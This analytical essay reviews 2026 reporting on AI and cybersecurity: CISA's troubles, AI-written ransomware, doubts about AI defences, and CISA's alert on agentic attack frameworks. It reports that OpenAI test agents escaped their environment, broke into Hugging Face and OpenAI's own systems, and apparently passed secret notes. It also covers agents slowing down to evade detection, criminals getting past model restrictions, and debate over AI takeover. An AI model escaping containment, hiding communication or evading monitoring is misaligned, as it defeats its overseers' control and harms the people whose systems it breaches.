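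The agencies' troubles matter for AI security mainly because a model that finds flaws faster makes nobody safer until someone has checked them, numbered them, passed on the warning and fixed the code. Noble argued that all of this defensive work depends on the CVE Program. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) makes a broader version of the argument about the June order, warning that testing models and sharing information about threats will not be enough if the government does not rebuild its expertise. The Brennan Center often criticizes the administration, but its argument on this point is hard to fault.

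People in the field disagree about who should run the programme. Noble thinks it relies too much on a single government. The European Union and another international group have started their own numbering systems as backups. CISA argues that national defence needs a "government-led system" and warns against fragmentation and privatisation. Noble was less worried about having several systems, and called the problem of translating between them "wholly solvable".

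In September 2026, CISA announced the end of a weekly list of new security flaws that it had published since 2004. Geller (2026) explained in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* that the agency now wanted defenders to rank flaws by risk, for instance by whether attackers can reach a system from the internet or automate the attack. This is a better response than publishing an ever longer list, although it requires more judgement from small organisations, which have the fewest experts.

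### The empty seats at RSAC

Noble and Ficorilli were speaking at the RSAC cybersecurity conference in San Francisco, which drew more than 43,000 people in March 2026. For the first time in years, the federal government sent no speakers. In January the organiser had hired Jen Easterly, who led CISA under Biden, as its chief executive. The administration then cancelled plans for officials from the White House, CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency to speak.

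It has never confirmed that Easterly's appointment was the reason. In Cybersecurity Dive, Geller called the withdrawal "apparent retaliation", citing a report by the news site Nextgov that officials planned to pull out because of the appointment. Calling it apparent retaliation is fair, given the timing.

Former officials told Geller what the government would miss. Allan Friedman, who promoted software ingredient lists at CISA, said criticism at the conference had improved the idea. Nick Leiserson, the former White House official from Geller's feature on software liability, said congressional staff had learned through RSAC and similar events that planned export controls would restrict security software. Jeff Greene, another former official, recalled "brutal" private meetings with companies about new regulations and said those meetings had made the policy better.

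Everyone Geller quoted on the decision thought it was a mistake, and most had worked in government or partnered with it. The article would have been stronger if it had also quoted someone who thought the conference wasn't essential. Its best evidence is the timing, because Trump's cybersecurity strategy had come out less than three weeks earlier with few details. Denise Anderson, who chairs the national council of ISACs, said that nobody understood what the strategy meant or how they could take part. The administration said it had consulted industry widely before publishing it.

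The boycott did not apply to every industry event. Andersen spoke at two cybersecurity conferences in Washington in September, a week apart, and Geller covered both.

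## What does his reporting show about AI in cyberattacks and defence?

The harm from the cuts at CISA will depend partly on how dangerous AI has made hackers, and security experts disagree about that. Attackers and defenders use much the same technology, so a model that can find a flaw in a program helps both the criminal who wants to exploit it and the company that wants to fix it.

People who think AI helps attackers more than defenders point to the work that follows the discovery of a flaw. An attacker may need only one working flaw, but the defender has to fix it on every affected machine. AI has sped up finding flaws more than fixing them. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, said that one attacker "can create work for millions of defenders" and that speed magnifies this advantage.

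AI also reduces the skill an attack requires. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, the security writer Bruce Schneier draws a comparison with doctors, who know how to poison people but rarely do, partly because their long training also teaches them ethics. An AI system gives people the advice without that training. AI companies try to make their models refuse requests for harmful advice, but Schneier doubts this will work for long, because people can run smaller open-source models on their own computers.

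Defenders also have advantages, since they can search their own code and networks before anyone attacks, and AI can sort through far more alerts than a human team can. *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity* (2024), from the Institute for Security and Technology, took this optimistic view of the near term. But 2024 models were much weaker at hacking than 2026 models, so the paper's conclusion is now mainly of historical interest.

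### AI-written malware and unskilled hackers

AI was already a large part of Geller's work in March 2026. Ten of the 18 articles that Cybersecurity Dive lists for him between 11 and 31 March have AI in the headline.

On 13 March he covered a report by X-Force, IBM's threat intelligence team, about malware that IBM named Slopoly. According to his article, a ransomware gang called Hive0163 used it early in 2026 to keep its access to a hacked server for more than a week. IBM concluded from the code that an AI model had written it, and that the model was probably not an advanced one because the code was poor. IBM called the malware "relatively unspectacular" but expected similar code to become common among criminals.

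IBM's main evidence is one program from one attack. IBM also sells security services, so its forecast deserves more caution than its analysis of the code. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, had reported that hackers were using AI to reduce the manual work in ransomware attacks, which supports the point about speed.

According to Geller's headline, even primitive AI-written malware helps hackers "thwart attribution". But IBM was predicting that gangs able to write new malware easily for every attack will be harder to identify by their code. In this case, it had identified the gang. Geller himself also refers to the "continuing failure of AI companies to prevent their models from facilitating crimes". IBM found that the hackers had got round the model's restrictions, but it didn't know which model they had used. If they ran an open-source one on their own machines, its developer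 could have done little to stop them.

Ten days later Geller reported in Cybersecurity Dive that Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cyber official who now works for the security firm Halcyon, expected AI to help novices more than skilled hackers in the near future. Novices can connect an AI model to other software and have it carry out a series of tasks. She warned that each attack may be easy to block, but a flood of them would exhaust the staff who have to check every alert.

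Kaiser described one gang that used AI for each part of a ransomware attack, joined the parts together badly and "forgot to make the keyhole". The malware locked the victim's files but had no way to unlock them, so the victim could not recover them even by paying. The flaw also ruined the gang's business, because victims won't pay if they know they can't get their files back.

The security company Sysdig uncovered a strikingly similar case that summer. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that an AI agent in a ransomware attack had rewritten its attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. A Sysdig specialist thought that someone with no ransomware skills might be able to do the same. But an analyst at another firm, Expel, noticed that this attack, too, had left the data unrecoverable, and that the AI may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom. The case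 supports Kaiser's prediction about novices and the point that their attacks can be both incompetent and destructive.

Jennifer Burnside of Google Cloud, who spoke on the same panel as Kaiser, said the answer was to "fight AI with AI" and have agents take over some of the laborious work. Google sells AI for this purpose. Kaiser recommended the more ordinary steps of patching quickly, strengthening logins and preparing to contain an attack and recover from it.

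### Has AI paid off for defenders?

Companies were buying AI defences before they had much proof that the products worked. On 20 March Geller covered a survey by the consulting firm EY of 500 senior security leaders at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 95 percent were already using AI in security, although two-thirds said they were still testing AI products. Ninety-six percent considered AI a core defence, and the same share considered hackers' use of it a major threat.

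The headline's claim that companies "aren't yet seeing returns" is slightly too strong. EY's *The AI landscape in cybersecurity* reports that 46 percent of the leaders using AI in security saw savings of less than $1 million from AI agents, and another 12 percent had saved nothing or had not kept track. The remaining 42 percent presumably saved more, and even savings below $1 million are returns, though small for companies of this size.

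EY, which advises companies on adopting AI, said savings were low because companies had automated single tasks when they should have handed whole operations to agents. The agents may also not have been good enough yet, an explanation that is less convenient for EY but fits the survey equally well. Staffing is another obstacle. Some 85 percent of the leaders required a human to take part in all major security decisions, but 90 percent had trouble finding and keeping people who could manage AI products.

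Geller found similar caution among the ISACs. Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality ISAC told a panel that automated warnings could become "noise" and that the groups could lose their members' trust as a result. Another worry was that AI analysis might make it impossible to trace information to its source. Lindemoen had seen no product "on the market right now that people trust", according to Cybersecurity Dive. The health ISAC was more open to the technology and was exploring whether AI could help it issue alerts and gather public information for its daily reports more quickly.

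The headline of Geller's 25 March article, "Do not shift budgets to AI", quotes Paul McCarty, who leads research at OpenSourceMalware, a database of threats. Many companies at the RSAC conference had told him they were taking money from existing security tools to buy AI. The headline makes him sound more hostile to AI than he is. He told the panel that he had "seen the light" about its value for defence, and that it brought him more good material than ever, which left him working harder. He didn't trust AI to work unsupervised, and said the rules it wrote for recognising malware were "probably crap" until someone had tested them.

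Adam Pennington, who oversees a widely used catalogue of hackers' techniques at MITRE, told the same panel that AI tools still raised too many false alarms. But he also described attackers who moved so fast that they stole data before defenders could respond. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he recommended improving basic protections so that more attacks fail at the start. McCarty agreed that the attacks were mostly familiar. For example, hackers were using AI to search for exposed security keys, which were already a problem for companies.

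These are practitioners' impressions, not measurements, but Pennington has less to gain commercially than most of the people Geller quoted that month. He also saw an opportunity in the attackers' speed, because it can reveal an attack. Companies had noticed intruders moving between their systems faster than any human team could.

Mandia was less hopeful. He told Otto that AI agents could slow themselves to a human pace to avoid detection. An agent that does this loses some of its advantage against any one victim but can still attack many at once.

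### The Hugging Face break-in and Black Hat

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into some of the systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face knew an autonomous AI system was responsible, but didn't know which model powered it until OpenAI said the models were its own. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the agents took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

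AI also helped defend against the break-in. Hugging Face's AI detection tools were the first to flag the attack, according to ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident*, but when the company tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, their restrictions got in the way. It used a Chinese model in its defence. Its chief science officer, Thomas Wolf, argued that a company under attack needs powerful tools "within hours or even minutes", as WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported. Restrictions that slow criminals down can therefore also slow their victims, unless AI companies can quickly recognise legitimate defenders.

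OpenAI staff first discussed the incident publicly on 5 August at Black Hat, a large security conference in Las Vegas, according to Forlini's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). They disclosed that, starting in late May, agents had also broken into infrastructure for OpenAI's own security tests, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Speakers at the packed session called the episode a "watershed moment" and urged organisations to invest in autonomous defences, according to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026).

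OpenAI has a commercial interest in that advice, because it sells the kind of model such defences need. A week earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been in Washington to press for the rapid release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

In *How AI anxieties dominated the summer’s big cybersecurity conference*, published a month after he attended, Geller (2026) wrote that a visitor would have been "hard-pressed to overhear a conversation that wasn't about AI". He attributed this to OpenAI and Anthropic models having broken out of their test environments and to nervousness about open-source Chinese models. The second worry looks more complicated after Hugging Face's experience, since a Chinese model had just helped a victim. Geller wrote that everyone wanted to know how AI would affect their own business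 or part of the country's infrastructure, and "few people had clear answers".

A reporter's notebook like this is good evidence of what worried the industry, but it can't show how often real attacks used AI. The Hugging Face case is also limited evidence of that, because no criminal was involved. It proved that a leading laboratory's models could break into a real company's systems, but the known criminal cases still included much cruder work.

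Research released around the conference was less dramatic than the talk there. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarised the findings as faster attacks on a larger scale, using the same methods. Later in August, Geller's colleague Jones (2026) reported a starker warning in *Frontier AI tipping the scales toward cyber adversaries*. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, which sells cyber defences, thought that AI was already speeding up attacks beyond what modern defences could handle.

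### Companies' own AI

In *Companies spending more on cybersecurity but still struggling with AI oversight*, published on 4 November, Geller (2026) covered a survey of IT and security workers by the security vendor DNSFilter. The survey found that companies were spending more on security but failing to deal with "shadow AI", AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval or knowledge. An employee who pastes customer records into such a tool may expose them even if no hacker is involved.

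Many of the workers lacked faith in how their companies governed security. Geller wrote that the findings "underscore the need for centralized management" of security products, and he did not attribute that conclusion to DNSFilter. A vendor's survey is weak support for advice on which security products companies should buy or how they should organise them.

The underlying problem is easier to accept because other surveys found it too. A 2026 survey of security chiefs by BCG, another consulting firm, found that 41 percent had formal AI governance policies, 23 percent monitored or logged their AI agents, and fewer than 20 percent monitored shadow AI. In EY's survey, 97 percent of security leaders called governance "essential" to getting value from AI, but only 26 percent had fully built it into the work of the business units that used AI. BCG and EY both sell advice on these matters, but executives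 have little reason to exaggerate their own companies' failings.

### CISA's advice on attacks by AI agents

The strongest evidence of real attacks came on 30 November, when CISA said in an alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), that it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. The attackers had used software that directs AI agents through some stages of a break-in. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, described the programs as penetration testing platforms, which companies also use to test their own defences.

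CISA called AI agents "super intelligence (SI) agents", the president's term, which doesn't mean that they are smarter than people. Geller (2026) used the plainer term "agentic AI" in *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks*.

He led with the agency's main point, that companies need the same protections as before, but more urgently. According to CISA, the agents use known techniques against known kinds of weakness, but let hackers attack more organisations, in more ways, and faster. CISA told organisations to take systems off the internet where they can, fix the most dangerous flaws first, adopt login checks that resist phishing, and give each account only the access it needs. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts.

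CISA has seen these incidents itself and has no product to sell, so its account is stronger evidence than a vendor's. But "numerous" could mean a dozen or several hundred, and a spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies had suffered such attacks. Alongside the alert, Greig mentioned other recent breaches at several federal departments, and Geller's examples included the College Board, an educational testing organisation. The timing alone doesn't show that AI agents were behind any of these breaches.

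### Did the emphasis change?

The advice in Geller's articles hardly changed between March and December. Kaiser's and Pennington's recommendations in the spring closely resemble CISA's list, and the idea that AI speeds up familiar attacks recurs throughout the period, as does Geller's scepticism about spending. In March he wrote that businesses were rushing to buy AI security services with little regard for whether they worked, and in November that teams were "rushing to buy and install defensive tools".

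In March, IBM's evidence was one badly written program, and Kaiser was mostly predicting what novices would do. By December, AI agents had broken into a well-known technology company, and the government was responding to attacks in which agents did part of the work. The threat Geller described had shifted from AI that helps a hacker write code towards AI that carries out parts of the attack.

Some of the difference may come from the type of article. Most of the March pieces covered conference panels or company studies, in which people make forecasts, while a government alert describes what has already happened.

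### Two hard years, or a manageable problem?

The most pessimistic forecast from the March conference appeared in CyberScoop. Mandia expected two to three years of upheaval, as did Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies, and Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command. Stamos told Otto that AI developers had found thousands of flaws that they lacked the capacity to check or fix. He thought AI might write sophisticated attack code on demand within six months or a year.

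Mandia and Stamos work for security companies, and Mandia's has built AI agents that break into networks. Even so, part of the forecast came true early, when Claude Mythos, the flaw-finding model that prompted Trump's June order, appeared that same spring. Stamos was more worried about the next step, when open-source Chinese models would give "every 19-year-old in St. Petersburg" the abilities of an elite researcher.

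By September other experts were pushing back. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who said people were using cybersecurity as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rejected a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He said Amodei had not explained how the swarm would break in, survive or escape the police. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, added that Anthropic's most capable models could not copy themselves and run elsewhere, because they need what are in effect supercomputers.

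These are good answers to the claim that AI will seize the internet, but Mandia and Stamos made a more modest prediction, that for a few years attackers will find flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Tait's argument is a weak response to that prediction, because criminals can use smaller models or pay for access to large ones. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, told Johnson that companies could monitor their agents and limit what they can do, though this would make the agents slower and less capable. Those limits would help prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face, but criminals won't restrict their own agents.

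FBI officials took a position between the two, close to what Geller's sources had been telling him since March. Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director, expected AI-assisted attacks to get worse but said that the measures that would have stopped past attacks would also stop those of the next 18 months. His colleague Colleen Ferranti said that organisations now had to install security fixes continuously instead of once a quarter, according to Starks (2026), in *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*. Organisations can probably handle most of these attacks with established controls if they apply them at that pace. A town or rural hospital with one overworked technician may be unable to do so, even if a large bank could.
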